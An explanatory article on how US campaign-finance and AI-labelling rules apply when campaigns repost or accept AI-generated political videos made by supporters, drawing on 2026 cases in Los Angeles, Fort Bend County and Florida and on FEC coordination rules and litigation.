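# Who is responsible for AI political content that supporters make and campaigns share

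## How does AI content made by supporters reach a campaign?

AI political content is video, images, audio or text about a candidate, party or cause that someone made with generative AI, software that creates such material from written instructions and sample files. Campaigns make some of this content themselves and spread some that supporters made. They repost supporters' content, accept it as a file, ask for it or pay the people who made it. This makes it unclear who is responsible if a clip deceives voters, omits a required notice or attributes invented words to a real person. The person who made the clip might have to answer for it, as might the campaign that shared it, whoever paid for it, the platform that carried it or the company whose model generated it.

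Individuals outside the campaigns brought the technology into American politics. A Reddit user coined the word "deepfake" in 2017 for pornography edited to include celebrities' faces, and it now means realistic synthetic media showing a real person saying or doing something they did not. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. The company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay a $1 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* (2026). That July an online creator posted a mock advertisement, titled as a parody, in which Kamala Harris, in a synthetic voice, calls herself a "deep state puppet." California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned it and two months later signed several laws on AI in politics.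 A federal judge then blocked one of them as a probable violation of free speech. No candidate's campaign published the calls or the parody, but in 2026 campaigns published such outside work under their own names.

### How much AI advertising there is

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, put spending on AI ads in the 2026 midterm cycle at $137 million in its October 15 release, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that this sum covers 220 ads through October 11, and that the group detected less than $50,000 in such spending in the 2024 campaigns. The ads ran in 34 states, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Many were more modest than the word "deepfake" suggests,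 since the count includes ads that use AI for as little as a stock shot of a handshake.

| Wesleyan count | Ads | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with no AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | | | |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| October 11, 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 88% | 73% |

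An AI label is a notice that someone generated or altered the content with AI, whoever paid for it, while a sponsor disclaimer names who paid.

The group explained its method in an earlier release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its staff followed news reports of AI ads, searched for ads that carry an AI label and looked for AI visuals while tracking ads on broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital platforms. They took spending estimates for each ad from AdImpact, a firm that monitors ad purchases. The group calls the result an undercount, because many uses of AI leave no visible trace and no federal rule requires a label.

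The $137 million total measures what sponsors spent on ads. A clip that a supporter uploads for free and a candidate reposts adds nothing to it, however many people watch, because no one bought airtime or placement. The Wesleyan figures therefore describe the professional market, and evidence on supporters' work has to come from individual cases.

### Who is involved

The content starts with an independent creator, meaning a person or small studio that makes political content without being a campaign's employee or contractor at the time. Campaigns prefer the word "supporter," which covers people ranging from a hobbyist with an AI subscription to the owner of a production company.

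The campaign consists of the candidate, the staff and the accounts they control. A campaign amplifies content when it reposts, uploads or pays to promote something that someone else made. A political intermediary, which can be a consultant, an agency, an outside group, a paid creator or a volunteer, may pass material from the creator to the campaign.

The campaign, an outside group, a private donor or the platform may pay the creator. X shares revenue with popular accounts, and the filmmaker Charlie Curran, whose videos figure in the first case below, earned $27,000 from it in two weeks, according to Pirate Wires' *The AI Filmmaker Outrunning Hollywood*. That money came from his short films generally, but it shows that a creator can have a financial reason to make a viral political video even if nobody in politics pays for it. The platform also hosts the video, and its ranking software influences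 how many people see it.

The last party is the model company, which built the system that generated the images or voices. It usually has no contact with the campaign. Its customer is the creator, who has agreed by contract to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of its models.

### Five routes

Reposting is the most familiar route. A creator publishes a clip on a public account without needing permission, and the campaign then shares it with its own, usually larger, audience. Making a video this way resembles other kinds of volunteering. In *LA mayor's race* (Haskell, 2026), ABC News Washington bureau chief Rick Klein compared it with giving money and knocking on doors as a way for supporters to take part.

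In a submission, the creator sends a file to the campaign, and someone there decides whether to publish it. Unlike with a repost, the campaign may be the first to publish the content, and its staff have had a chance to ask how it was made.

Sometimes the campaign asks supporters for content first, by announcing a contest, calling for memes or supplying a theme. None of the three cases below is known to have begun with a request for AI videos, though Spencer Pratt's mayoral campaign in Los Angeles did something similar with other material. It "tapped an army of freelance 'clippers'" to cut short videos of him criticizing the city's leaders, according to Michigan Public's *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'* (2026). This was a request if the clippers were unpaid, and a purchase or a hiring if the campaign paid them.

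A campaign, or someone acting for it, can buy a finished clip or commission a new one. It can also hire the creator as an employee or contractor, who is then no longer an independent creator. The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart. In one case, governed by British law, the party Advance UK paid an anonymous collective to make campaign content. The same collective had invented Danny Bones, an AI-generated rapper whose videos target Muslims and have drawn millions of views. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) described the arrangement both as paying the collective and as hiring it. The distinction matters because a party that buys a video is responsible for that video, while hiring its makers raises the question of whether the party also stands behind whatever they post elsewhere.

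### Why the route matters in campaign finance

How American campaign-finance law applies depends on what a campaign received, who provided it and who paid for it. A committee is the legal body that raises and spends money for a candidate, party or cause and must report it. Some AI rules apply only to committees. California's law on AI labels, for instance, applies to political committees, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

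A contribution is money or anything else of value that someone gives a campaign to influence an election. A contribution of something other than money is called an in-kind contribution, and it counts against the same limits as cash. If a supporter buys $2,000 worth of posters and delivers them to a candidate for the US House of Representatives, the candidate's committee must report a $2,000 in-kind contribution. The federal limit for 2025 and 2026 was $3,500 from one person to one candidate per election, so the supporter can give that candidate up to $1,500 more for that election.

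It is harder to put a price on an AI video than on a poster. A studio could charge thousands of dollars for a minute of film that a supporter may be able to make in an evening with a monthly subscription. Federal law also does not count the unpaid services of individual volunteers as contributions. Much then depends on coordination, meaning contact between a campaign and an outside spender that makes the law treat the spending as a contribution. Wendy Carrillo, who wrote California's AI label law as a state legislator, said of the Los Angeles videos that people who make content and end up "gifting them to a campaign" can also learn the legal implications (*Batman, AI and the LA race*, a Southern California News Group report carried by the Miami Herald, 2026). Carrillo supported Pratt's opponent Karen Bass.

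The campaign-finance rules depend on the office. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the law only for elections to the presidency, the Senate and the House. States write the rules for governors, legislators and local officials, and some cities add their own. Florida caps what one person may give a candidate for governor at $3,000 per election, so an unreported gift of video could break the limit there. Texas sets no cap for most state and county offices, so the main issue would be whether the campaign had to report the gift.

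### Los Angeles: a filmmaker's clips on a candidate's account

The 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles is the best-known example of reposting. Bass, the incumbent, faced city council member Nithya Raman and Pratt, a registered Republican and former villain of the MTV series *The Hills*. Pratt entered politics after his house burned down in the Palisades fire. In the weeks before the June 2 primary, AI videos that cast Pratt as a film hero spread widely on X.

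The most famous video came from Curran, founder of the production company Menace Studio. His 99-second film borrows from Christopher Nolan's Batman series. Newsom eats cake, Harris drinks vodka from the bottle, Bass wears the Joker's makeup and Raman appears as a puppet, until Pratt arrives as Batman and the crowd pelts the rulers with food. TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake* reported that Curran had said he makes his videos with Seedance, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Another clip cast Pratt as Luke Skywalker against Bass as Darth Vader.

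Other people besides Curran also made pro-Pratt videos. The group Latinos for Spencer Pratt posted a Spanish-language video of Pratt wheeling Bass away in a dumpster, and another creator recut the 2004 film *Downfall* with Bass as Hitler. One video purported to be a Bass campaign ad. Washington Monthly (2026) concluded that most of the pro-Pratt AI videos came from outside his campaign and that his X account shared some of them.

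By early June, the Batman video had passed five million views on X, and a clip of four women confessing to one another after a pilates class that they would vote for Pratt had nearly two million, according to Schneid (2026), in *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign*. Pratt had more than a million followers there. How much the videos helped is less clear. None of the AI clips he shared had drawn as many views as an ordinary ad by his own campaign, filmed partly at his burned lot, which drew more than 14 million, the Los Angeles Times found in *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race*. View counts also include people who live far from the city, and Pratt did not reach the runoff. By late October, Patton (2026), in *Spencer Pratt Questions Nithya Raman's Use of 'You Can See Everything' Footage*, described him as the former opponent of Raman, who was still a candidate.

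Pratt told CNN that outside supporters had made many of the videos. He suggested that he shares so much of their work that he may not look closely at each video. "I'm excited that anybody is sharing anything that they feel like is positive," he said. His campaign said it had not commissioned the Batman film. The Miami Herald reported that when the Southern California News Group asked whether the campaign had coordinated any of the videos with their creators, the campaign pointed to the CNN interview and did not directly answer.

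A campaign can truthfully say that it ordered nothing and still have discussed a video with its maker before release. Nothing in the reporting shows that this happened with Curran, and a campaign may have many reasons for declining a reporter's question. But the statement that the videos were fan-made covers only who produced them. By saying he did not review every clip, Pratt supports his claim that he did not direct the creators, but he also concedes that videos could go out to a million followers without anyone in charge having checked them.

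Bass called the videos "very scary" and objected to their violence. Karen North, who studies digital media at the University of Southern California, distinguished them from deepfakes because viewers generally recognize a superhero story as exaggerated satire. That is plausible for a Batman video but less so for a fake campaign ad. California's label law added to the uncertainty because it applies to a committee that creates or "originally distributes" an AI ad. Carrillo wanted lawmakers to close what she called a loophole for reposts.

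Curran later made an ad for Steve Hilton, who was running for governor of California against Xavier Becerra. The ad was titled "The People vs The Machine," according to the Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt AI ad creator makes ad for Steve Hilton*. It is not clear whether anyone paid Curran, and an ad "for" a candidate can be made on the candidate's behalf or simply in the candidate's favor. Hilton's campaign may have bought the ad, or Curran may have made it unasked, as he had for Pratt. The FEC had no role in either contest, since one was for city office and the other for state office.

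### Fort Bend County: a file from a supporter

The county judge of Fort Bend County, in the Houston area of Texas, is mainly the head of the county government, despite the title. Daniel Wong, a Republican, had been interim county judge since April 2026 and was running for a full term in the November 3 election against Dexter McCoy, a Democratic county commissioner.

On October 23, Wong's campaign posted a video of AI-generated scenes in which Black residents thanked him for a job, for food and for help keeping the lights on. *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video* (Pedler, 2026) reports that viewers noticed visual distortions and voices that sounded alike. One speaker wore a hat that misspelled Wong's name and stood before a roadside sign full of illegible letters. A caption, written in the first person as Wong, thanked the people "who believe in me—and who made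 this video." The county Republican Party also shared the video.

McCoy accused Wong of "stealing the faces of ordinary people to fake support from Black voters." Bobby Eberle, Wong's communications director, replied that a supporter, a Black Democrat, had sent the video and that the campaign had not helped plan or produce it. "Our social media person posted it online," he said, and the campaign took it down when the controversy began. Eberle said the creator had told him that the people shown, who were also supporters, had consented. Pedler had not been able to verify that.

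This is a submission, and Eberle's account makes that unusually clear. The campaign received a file, a staff member uploaded it, and the post went out with thanks in the candidate's voice. The campaign did more of the publishing than in the Los Angeles case, and the creator did less. Nobody had to prove contact between the two sides, because the campaign volunteered it as a defense. It argued that whoever made the video was responsible for it, and that the maker was someone else, a Democrat.

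The caption weakens that argument. Whatever the creator intended, the post presented the figures as real supporters who believed in Wong and had made the video, and it gave no sign that they were synthetic. If Eberle is right, real people were behind the generated images and did support Wong, so the endorsement was genuine and only the footage was invented. Voters still could not have known which part was real. Eberle's remark that he would love to "make a real video with them in it" suggests that the campaign could have asked for one at the start. It would then have learned whether they consented before it published the post. Texas law governs this case because the office is a county one.

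### Florida: from local Republicans to the "War Room"

In Florida, Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins was running in the Republican primary for governor against Byron Donalds, a member of Congress endorsed by President Donald Trump. This was a state race, even though Donalds held federal office.

On June 2, 2026, an X account named Collins War Room posted a video of a future Florida under Governor Donalds. The caption, shown in WUFT's *Here's how artificial intelligence is shaping this election season* (2026), was "Our supporters have outdone themselves with this one!" In the video, data centers have overrun the state, and an AI-generated Donalds has guards drag away a working man who begs for relief from his utility bills. Collins, in a costume like Captain America's, then fights his way in and kicks Donalds in the face. The video had more than 70,000 views by June 10, a small audience compared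 with Curran's.

Michael Thompson, who owns a business selling THC sweets and an AI-assisted marketing company called Green Peak Media, made the clips that appeared on the War Room account. He told the Miami Herald, in *'The future' of Florida campaigns has arrived, and it's created by AI*, that he used AI tools along with software and "synthetic" assistants of his own. He had heard Collins talk about data centers at a local event and decided that the candidate needed better marketing. Thompson denied coordinating with the campaign and said he had shared the clips with fellow Republicans in Polk County before they appeared on the account. He said "maybe" to working for Collins if the campaign offered him a job.

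The case falls between reposting and submission. Thompson did not describe sending the campaign a file, and the campaign spoke of "resharing." But by his account the clip passed through local party members first, and it is unknown how it got from them to the War Room. Those Republicans acted as intermediaries, whether or not they saw themselves that way. In a chain like this, a campaign can receive a video from people it knows without ever dealing with the creator. Anyone trying to establish contact between the creator and the campaign would have to question the intermediaries.

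It can be unclear whether an account that shares supporters' content speaks for the campaign. The War Room account described itself as official. Collins's wife, his senior adviser John Cardillo and his press secretary Jason Puwalski reposted other videos from Thompson's series, and Collins called a Lego-style song attacking Donalds "pretty cool." A press secretary's repost is harder to classify than a candidate's. The press secretary may just like the video, but voters and reporters have little reason to read the repost that way.

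The campaign did not respond to the Miami Herald, but it did answer Action News Jax, a local television station that asked about the missing AI label. According to the station's report, *AI video depicting US Rep. Byron Donalds shared by opponent's campaign*, a spokesperson said that because the campaign had not created the video, it regarded the post as "resharing an article or favorable news media of Jay." Florida has required labels on certain AI political ads since July 2024, according to the Florida Senate's summary of the measure, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Political Advertising* (2024). Whether the requirement applied to this post had not been tested.

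The comparison with a news article is only partly convincing. Campaigns do share favorable coverage they had no part in producing, but a newspaper has an editor and a reputation to protect, and readers can tell who published the story. The War Room caption credited only "our supporters," which presented the video as coming from Collins's side without naming its maker. Donalds said of such clips that people should be able "to protect your name, image and likeness."

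### Federal races

AI content was common in the 2026 federal contests, but the prominent examples came from committees. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign released an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue, as Rogelberg described. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of the party's senators, shared a video that manipulated Talarico's image to make him appear to speak his own tweets. In a Republican House primary in Kentucky, super PACs, which may raise unlimited money if they stay independent of candidates, ran AI ads that both sides condemned. One showed Representative Thomas Massie escorting two Democratic colleagues into a room, Schneid reported.

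In each of those contests, a committee was responsible for the ad, and the FEC had authority over that committee's spending. The clips of Pratt, Wong and Collins came from private individuals and supported candidates for city, county and state office. Campaign-finance complaints about them would have to go to state or local authorities under California, Texas or Florida law.

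## When does a supporter's work count as a contribution to the campaign?

In a federal race, a supporter's video counts as a contribution if the supporter spent money on it in coordination with the campaign and no exemption applies. The Federal Election Campaign Act treats money spent in cooperation with a candidate, or at the candidate's "request or suggestion," as a contribution to that candidate. Without this rule, a donor who had reached the contribution limit could keep helping by paying the candidate's bills directly. The act covers only federal races, so it doesn't apply to the 2026 cases from Los Angeles, Fort Bend County and Florida.

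Whether content that supporters make counts as a contribution depends mostly on the exemptions. The FEC wrote the main ones in 2006 with bloggers in mind. They fit AI video fairly well when little money is involved, but less well as the sums grow.

### The test for a coordinated message

Section 109.21 of the FEC's regulations, *What is a “coordinated communication”?* in the eCFR, sets a three-part test covering who paid for the message, what it contains and how the payer dealt with the campaign. The FEC treats the payment as an in-kind contribution only if the message meets all three parts.

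The payment requirement is the easiest to meet. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for the message "in whole or in part." A supporter who buys $400 of credits from a video generator to make the message has paid for part of it, even if the campaign covers the rest. If the campaign pays for everything, the message is the campaign's own ad.

The message's content must meet at least one of five standards. The first covers electioneering communications, which are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election. The other four apply only to public communications, a federal category of political messages that includes online material only when someone pays to place or promote it. Three of those four cover messages that republish the campaign's own material, messages that expressly ask people to elect or defeat a candidate, and messages that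 no reasonable person could take as anything but an appeal to vote for or against someone.

Under the remaining standard, a public communication also qualifies, even without an appeal for votes, if it refers to a House or Senate candidate and reaches that candidate's district or state in the 90 days before the election. For the general election of November 3, 2026, that period began on August 5. For presidential candidates, the period starts 120 days before a state's primary and lasts until the general election. A satirical film about a member of Congress that never mentions voting would qualify in September if someone paid to show it to people in the district.

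Any of several kinds of contact between the payer and the campaign can meet the conduct part. The campaign may have asked for or suggested the message, or agreed to one the payer proposed, as when a creator writes "I could do one about the port" and the campaign replies "yes, please." The campaign may also have been materially involved in decisions about the content, audience, outlet or timing, for instance by telling a creator to cut a joke or hold a clip until after a debate. Or the two may have had a substantial discussion in which the campaign passed on plans or needs that then shaped the message. The payer and the campaign need not have agreed on anything or formally worked together.

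Creators who work from public material have a safe harbor. The FEC's plain-language guide, *Coordinated communications*, lists candidates' speeches, interviews, press releases and websites among the sources that do not create coordination through involvement or discussion. Someone who hears a candidate speak at a local event and then makes a video about it has not coordinated with the campaign. The safe harbor does not cover a video the campaign asked for, even if every fact in it came from the candidate's website.

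Two more conduct standards matter for creators who sell their work. One covers a common vendor, a firm that works for the campaign and then for an outside group. The other covers a former employee or contractor of the campaign who later pays for a message or works for someone who does. Both apply for 120 days after the work for the campaign, and only if the firm or person used or passed on inside information from the campaign that mattered to the message. Suppose a studio makes ads for a Senate candidate in August, and a super PAC hires it in October. If the studio uses what it learned about the campaign's plans in the super PAC's ads, the super PAC has made an in-kind contribution. The candidate has not accepted one, however, unless the campaign requested the ads, took part in decisions about them or had a substantial discussion about them. A studio can protect itself with a written firewall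 policy that separates the people working for the two clients, as long as the policy works in practice.

### Why a free post usually falls outside the test

An ordinary post on X or Instagram meets none of the five content standards. It is not a broadcast, and it is not a public communication, because section 100.26 of the regulations excludes internet messages unless someone places or promotes them "for a fee" on another person's site or platform. In *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2024), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit explained that a campaign therefore does not have to put a value on an unpaid post or report it, even if the author wrote it with the campaign and it helped the candidate a great deal.

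That settles the status of the post, but the supporter may also have spent money making it. Under section 109.20(b) of the FEC's *Coordination* rules, coordinated spending that does not go toward a coordinated communication is still an in-kind contribution unless another rule exempts it.

Two rules exempt certain unpaid internet activity by individuals. Section 100.94 excludes it from the definition of a contribution, and section 100.155 excludes it from the definition of an expenditure. The rules cover the unpaid work of a person or group and their use of equipment or services for it, whether they act "independently or in coordination with" a candidate. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of someone who pays for Wi-Fi at an internet café to write a blog post with a campaign. That person does not have to report the cost of the Wi-Fi.

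The exemption seems to extend naturally to an AI subscription, since the regulation covers software as well as computers, and a video generator is software used over the internet. The argument against this is that a computer has many uses, while credits bought to generate one political film are used up in making it, as paper and ink are used up in printing a leaflet. The FEC also wrote the exemption in 2006, when a person at home could not pay by the minute for video that would otherwise need a film crew. The exemption has no dollar limit, so read literally, it would cover a supporter who spent $40,000 on generation for a single free post that the campaign had asked for.

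The exemption is narrower for organizations. When the FEC adopted it, the commissioners explained that a political committee still makes an expenditure when it buys computers for people to use in campaigning online or pays their salaries. A business makes an in-kind contribution if it gives its employees software for the specific purpose of influencing a federal election through online political activity. Section 100.94 does cover companies that are wholly owned by individuals and earn their money mainly from internet activity. A one-person video studio might qualify, but a production company that also shoots weddings and corporate films probably would not.

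The extension to companies suggests that the exemption also covers creators who earn money from their posts. Although the exemption protects "uncompensated" activity, it would be odd for an individual to lose it for taking a share of a platform's revenue when a company that lives on internet income can use it. Money from a donor or political committee is different. Under the act, if someone pays a person for work that a campaign receives free of charge, that payment is itself a contribution from whoever made it.

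### Republication covers outsiders who spread a campaign's material

Section 109.23, the republication rule, applies to an outsider who pays to distribute material that the campaign prepared. If a donor buys airtime for a candidate's own ad, the donor has made a contribution, even if the two never spoke. The candidate has not received a contribution unless the donor and the campaign coordinated the distribution. In most of the AI cases, the campaign instead shares material that a supporter made.

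Under a matching provision in the section 109.21 test, a campaign does not "request" that an outsider spread a photograph or video merely by producing it. For republished material, the FEC looks only at what the campaign did after preparing the original.

Section 109.23 covers outsiders who distribute material the campaign prepared, so it does not apply when the campaign shares a supporter's work. A campaign that reposts a supporter's film is spreading its own message. If it pays the platform to promote the film, it must report the payment as an ordinary campaign expenditure.

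That payment could complicate the supporter's position, though. Once the campaign pays to promote the film, it becomes a public communication. The supporter has paid for part of it, and the campaign has helped decide how to distribute it. On a strict reading, this meets all three parts of the test, and the supporter's production costs become an in-kind contribution. On a more generous reading, the supporter paid to make a film that was posted for free, and the campaign's later decision to run it as an ad cannot turn that earlier spending into a contribution. The second reading seems fairer to a supporter who had no say in the promotion, but the wording of the rule does not exclude the first.

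The republication rule can also apply to a supporter who builds an AI video from campaign material. A supporter who takes 30 seconds of the candidate's latest ad, surrounds it with generated scenes and pays to promote the video has financed the republication of campaign material "in part." The exceptions cover news stories, material used to argue for the candidate's defeat, and brief quotations that show the candidate's position within the person's own message. The rule's application is less clear if the supporter only gives the campaign's photographs to a model, which then generates a new image of the candidate. The better view is probably that this is not republication, because nothing the campaign made appears in the new image.

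### A file handed to the campaign

A finished file that a supporter sends to the campaign could be volunteer work, which does not count as a contribution, or a gift of goods, which does. It resembles a gift of goods because the campaign receives and keeps it, like the posters in the earlier example, but it resembles volunteer work because almost all of its value may come from the supporter's hours.

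The sensible approach is to consider the supporter's labor and expenses separately. If an individual made the video without pay, the labor is volunteer work, no matter what a studio would have charged. The supporter's expenses are usually a subscription fee or a few hundred dollars in credits. If the campaign posts the file online without paying for placement, the internet exemption should cover those expenses, because the supporter used the software for unpaid internet activity in coordination with a candidate.

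The exemption becomes harder to rely on if the campaign puts the video on television. The supporter's work then has less to do with internet activity, and the credits look like materials donated for a broadcast ad. The supporter may not know in advance how the campaign will use the video. When it accepts the file, a careful campaign would therefore ask what the supporter spent, and it would report that amount if it buys airtime.

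None of this helps a studio that assigns paid staff to the job, because they are not volunteers. The value of their time counts as a contribution unless one of the internet exemptions covers the video. Whether one does depends on a ten-year-old dispute about a super PAC.

### Correct the Record and the cost of making a free post

Correct the Record was a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election. When it split from its parent organization in 2015, it announced that it would buy no advertising and claimed it could therefore work directly with Clinton's campaign, though super PACs must usually be independent of the campaigns they support. Its officers relied on the rule that free online posts are not public communications.

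The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in October 2016 that Correct the Record, a super PAC, had spent up to $5.95 million in coordination with Hillary Clinton's campaign without reporting any of it as a contribution. Correct the Record had staffed a 30-person "war room" during Clinton's testimony to Congress about the 2012 attack in Benghazi. It also commissioned a poll during a primary debate, announced more than $1 million for a team to answer Clinton's critics online, and hired a firm to book her allies on radio and television.

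The FEC had only four of its six seats filled in 2019, when it split two to two on whether to investigate. The two commissioners who voted no argued that if a post is exempt, so is everything that goes into it, including travel, consultants, graphic designers, videographers and actors. LexBlog's *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy* (2024) describes other groups that had used the same logic to apply the exemption to consultants' travel and to media training for a candidate's allies.

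The D.C. Circuit rejected this reading in July 2024. Judge Cornelia Pillard, writing for the court, used the debate poll as her main example. A poll that a group commissions for a candidate is normally a contribution, but under the two commissioners' theory it would stop being one once someone published the results on a blog for free. Pillard concluded that the exemption cannot cover spending "only tangentially related" to an eventual post. The court also held that the two commissioners should not have dismissed the evidence of coordination, since Correct the Record had openly announced that it was coordinating.

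The production costs of a free online video are exempt by common assumption, but the court did not rule on them. The Campaign Legal Center did not challenge the exemption for unpaid posts themselves, and it apparently accepted that some of the costs behind them are exempt too, including the cost of producing videos that a group posts online. Since nobody had asked the judges to decide exactly which costs qualify, they left that to the FEC.

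The FEC has not settled when a supporter's work counts as a contribution. On October 10, 2024, its commissioners again declined, this time by four votes to two, to find reason to believe that anyone had broken the law. They then voted five to one to dismiss the complaint. Four of them explained that the five-year period for seeking penalties had expired, both organizations had shut down and the agency had better uses for its resources. The commission's lawyers set out these reasons and the views of individual commissioners in the *Federal Election Commission's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for an Order* (2024).

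The chairman, Sean Cooksey, thought the polling was too remote from any post to be exempt. But staffing, technology and design costs for internet messages were generally not contributions in his view, even when a group coordinated them with a candidate. On that reading, a studio's AI tools and editors would be exempt as long as nobody paid to promote the result. The Hill's *Court rebukes FEC for failing to investigate ‘extreme example’ of coordination* reports that Lee Goodman, a former FEC chairman, had wanted the commission to exempt software, staff time and production costs, among other things. Ellen Weintraub, who cast the only vote against dismissal, thought the commission should have enforced the law both times. She wrote that it had been "too credulous" at first and had then decided that too much time had passed.

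Later that month the commissioners voted five to one to have their lawyers draft a proposed rule on input costs, the FEC's term for the money spent to produce a free post. The Campaign Legal Center went back to court and argued that this did not satisfy the D.C. Circuit's instructions. In *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed. He wrote that the agency had "apparently charted a careful path to avoid investigating," but held that it was free to dismiss the complaint on new grounds. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the group appealed on February 11, 2025, and two days later asked the appeals court to put the appeal on hold. The full D.C. Circuit had meanwhile agreed to rehear another case, *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC*, about whether courts can review dismissals that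 rest on the commission's discretion.

Individuals therefore have clearer protection than organizations. A hobbyist can rely on section 100.94, which explicitly protects unpaid internet activity. A studio or political committee that falls outside that section has to argue that the exemption for a free post also covers the cost of producing it. If a studio spends $8,000 in staff time on a free clip that a campaign requested, Cooksey would count none of it as a contribution. A commissioner who took a narrower view of the exemption could count all $8,000, and if the studio is a corporation, the entire contribution would be illegal.

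### What three versions of a video would cost

The following calculations use the $3,500 individual limit. They assume that the general election is weeks away, that the video urges people to vote for a US House candidate, and that its creator has given the campaign nothing else.

| Situation | Amount that counts | Room left under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist spends $400 on generation credits, has no contact with the campaign and posts the video for free | $0 | $3,500 |
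| The same hobbyist makes and posts the video after the campaign sends a message asking for one | $0 if the internet exemption covers the credits, $400 if it does not | $3,500 or $3,100 |
| An incorporated studio pays $5,000 to promote the video at the campaign's suggestion | At least $5,000 | None, because corporations may not contribute |

In the first case, the hobbyist paid for the message, but the free post meets no content standard and the hobbyist had no contact with the campaign. The campaign can repost the video afterward without changing this. If the hobbyist then paid to promote the video, still without any contact, that would be an independent expenditure. It would have no limit, but the hobbyist would have to report it to the FEC once it passed $250 in a year.

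In the second case, the campaign's message is enough to meet the conduct part of the test. The content part fails because nobody paid to place or promote the post, so the post is not a coordinated communication. The $400 is still coordinated spending under section 109.20(b), but section 100.94 exempts unpaid internet activity even when a person coordinates it with a candidate. The hobbyist makes a contribution only if the credits, like paper and ink, fall outside the protected "equipment or services." Even then, the amount is far below the limit, and in practice the campaign would just have to report it.

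The third case is the serious one because it meets all three parts of the test. The studio paid, the promotion fee made the video a public communication that asks for votes, and the campaign suggested the spending. The $5,000 is therefore an in-kind contribution. Section 109.22 prohibits anyone who cannot legally contribute from paying for a coordinated communication, and corporations have long been barred from contributing, so the studio's spending would be illegal even if it had paid only $50. The section on internet activity would not exempt the spending even if the studio qualified as an internet company, because the exemption does not cover payments for public communications.

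If the owner had paid as an individual, the $5,000 would have exceeded the limit by $1,500, or by $1,900 if $400 in production costs also counted. Many small studios are limited liability companies (LLCs). The FEC treats an LLC as a corporation if it has chosen to be taxed as one, and attributes a single-owner LLC's contributions to the owner if it has not.

The studio's spending was illegal because of the campaign's suggestion. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, corporations have been free to spend as much as they like on ads about candidates if they act independently. If the studio had spent the same $5,000 on the same video without any word from the campaign, it would have done nothing wrong, as long as it filed its reports and put the required notice on the ad.

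### What would prove a request

Much can depend on whether the campaign suggested a video, and the evidence is usually in private messages. The strongest evidence would be a dated text, email or direct message in which the candidate or a staff member asks for a video, followed by the video. The dates matter as much as the wording, because a video that already existed on Monday cannot have been made in response to a message sent on Tuesday. Records from the creator's account with the AI company could show when the creator generated the first scenes. Even if the video came first, the message might have asked the creator to promote it, which is enough to meet the standard.

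Indirect evidence can also help. A creator might have used a recording, slogan or photograph that the campaign had not yet released. Drafts might show changes that follow a staff member's comments. A clip attacking an opponent over a particular vote might appear an hour before the campaign's announcement on the same subject. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, so a complainant would probably need more than one.

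A repost is much weaker evidence that the campaign was involved in making the video. It shows that the campaign liked the video, but the campaign may not have known about it until it appeared. Publicly thanking the creator adds little. "Send us more like this" comes closer to making the creator's work a contribution, because it could be a request for the next video, even though it isn't evidence that the campaign requested the last one.

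It also matters whom the campaign asked. When the FEC adopted the standard in 2003, it explained that the standard was aimed at requests to a select audience. A campaign meets it by emailing a chosen group of creators to ask for videos, but not by inviting the whole public to make them on an open web page. An open meme contest therefore carries less legal risk for a campaign than a private chat with a few chosen supporters, even though the contest may produce far more material.

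The person making the request must also have authority to speak for the campaign. The FEC's definition of an agent requires actual authority, which the campaign can give expressly or by implication. A volunteer who tells a friend that the candidate "would love a video" probably lacks that authority, unless the campaign had put the volunteer in charge of finding creators. If a video passed through intermediaries, an investigator would therefore have to learn what the campaign had allowed each of them to say.

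An outside group usually cannot get private evidence of coordination. Anyone may file a complaint, but the FEC investigates only if four commissioners find "reason to believe" that a violation occurred. At that stage the complainant has only public information. Correct the Record was unusual because its own staff had told newspapers that they were coordinating with the Clinton campaign. The D.C. Circuit held that, after such an announcement, the Campaign Legal Center did not need to prove coordination separately for each activity. A complainant has much less evidence when a campaign says nothing, or says only that it did not commission a video.

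### Party committees can now coordinate without a limit

Until 2026, a political party faced a separate limit on what it could spend in coordination with its candidates. In 2024 the limits ranged from $123,600 to $3.7 million for a Senate race and from $61,800 to $123,600 for a House race, depending on the state, CBS News reported. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, whose manipulated video of James Talarico figured in the Texas Senate race, challenged the limits in 2022 along with the party's House committee and two candidates, including JD Vance.

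On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court held that limits on coordinated party expenditures violate the First Amendment, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026) reports that the vote was six to three and that the majority overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld the limits. National party committees and the federal accounts of state parties may now spend as much as they want on a federal candidate in full consultation with that candidate.

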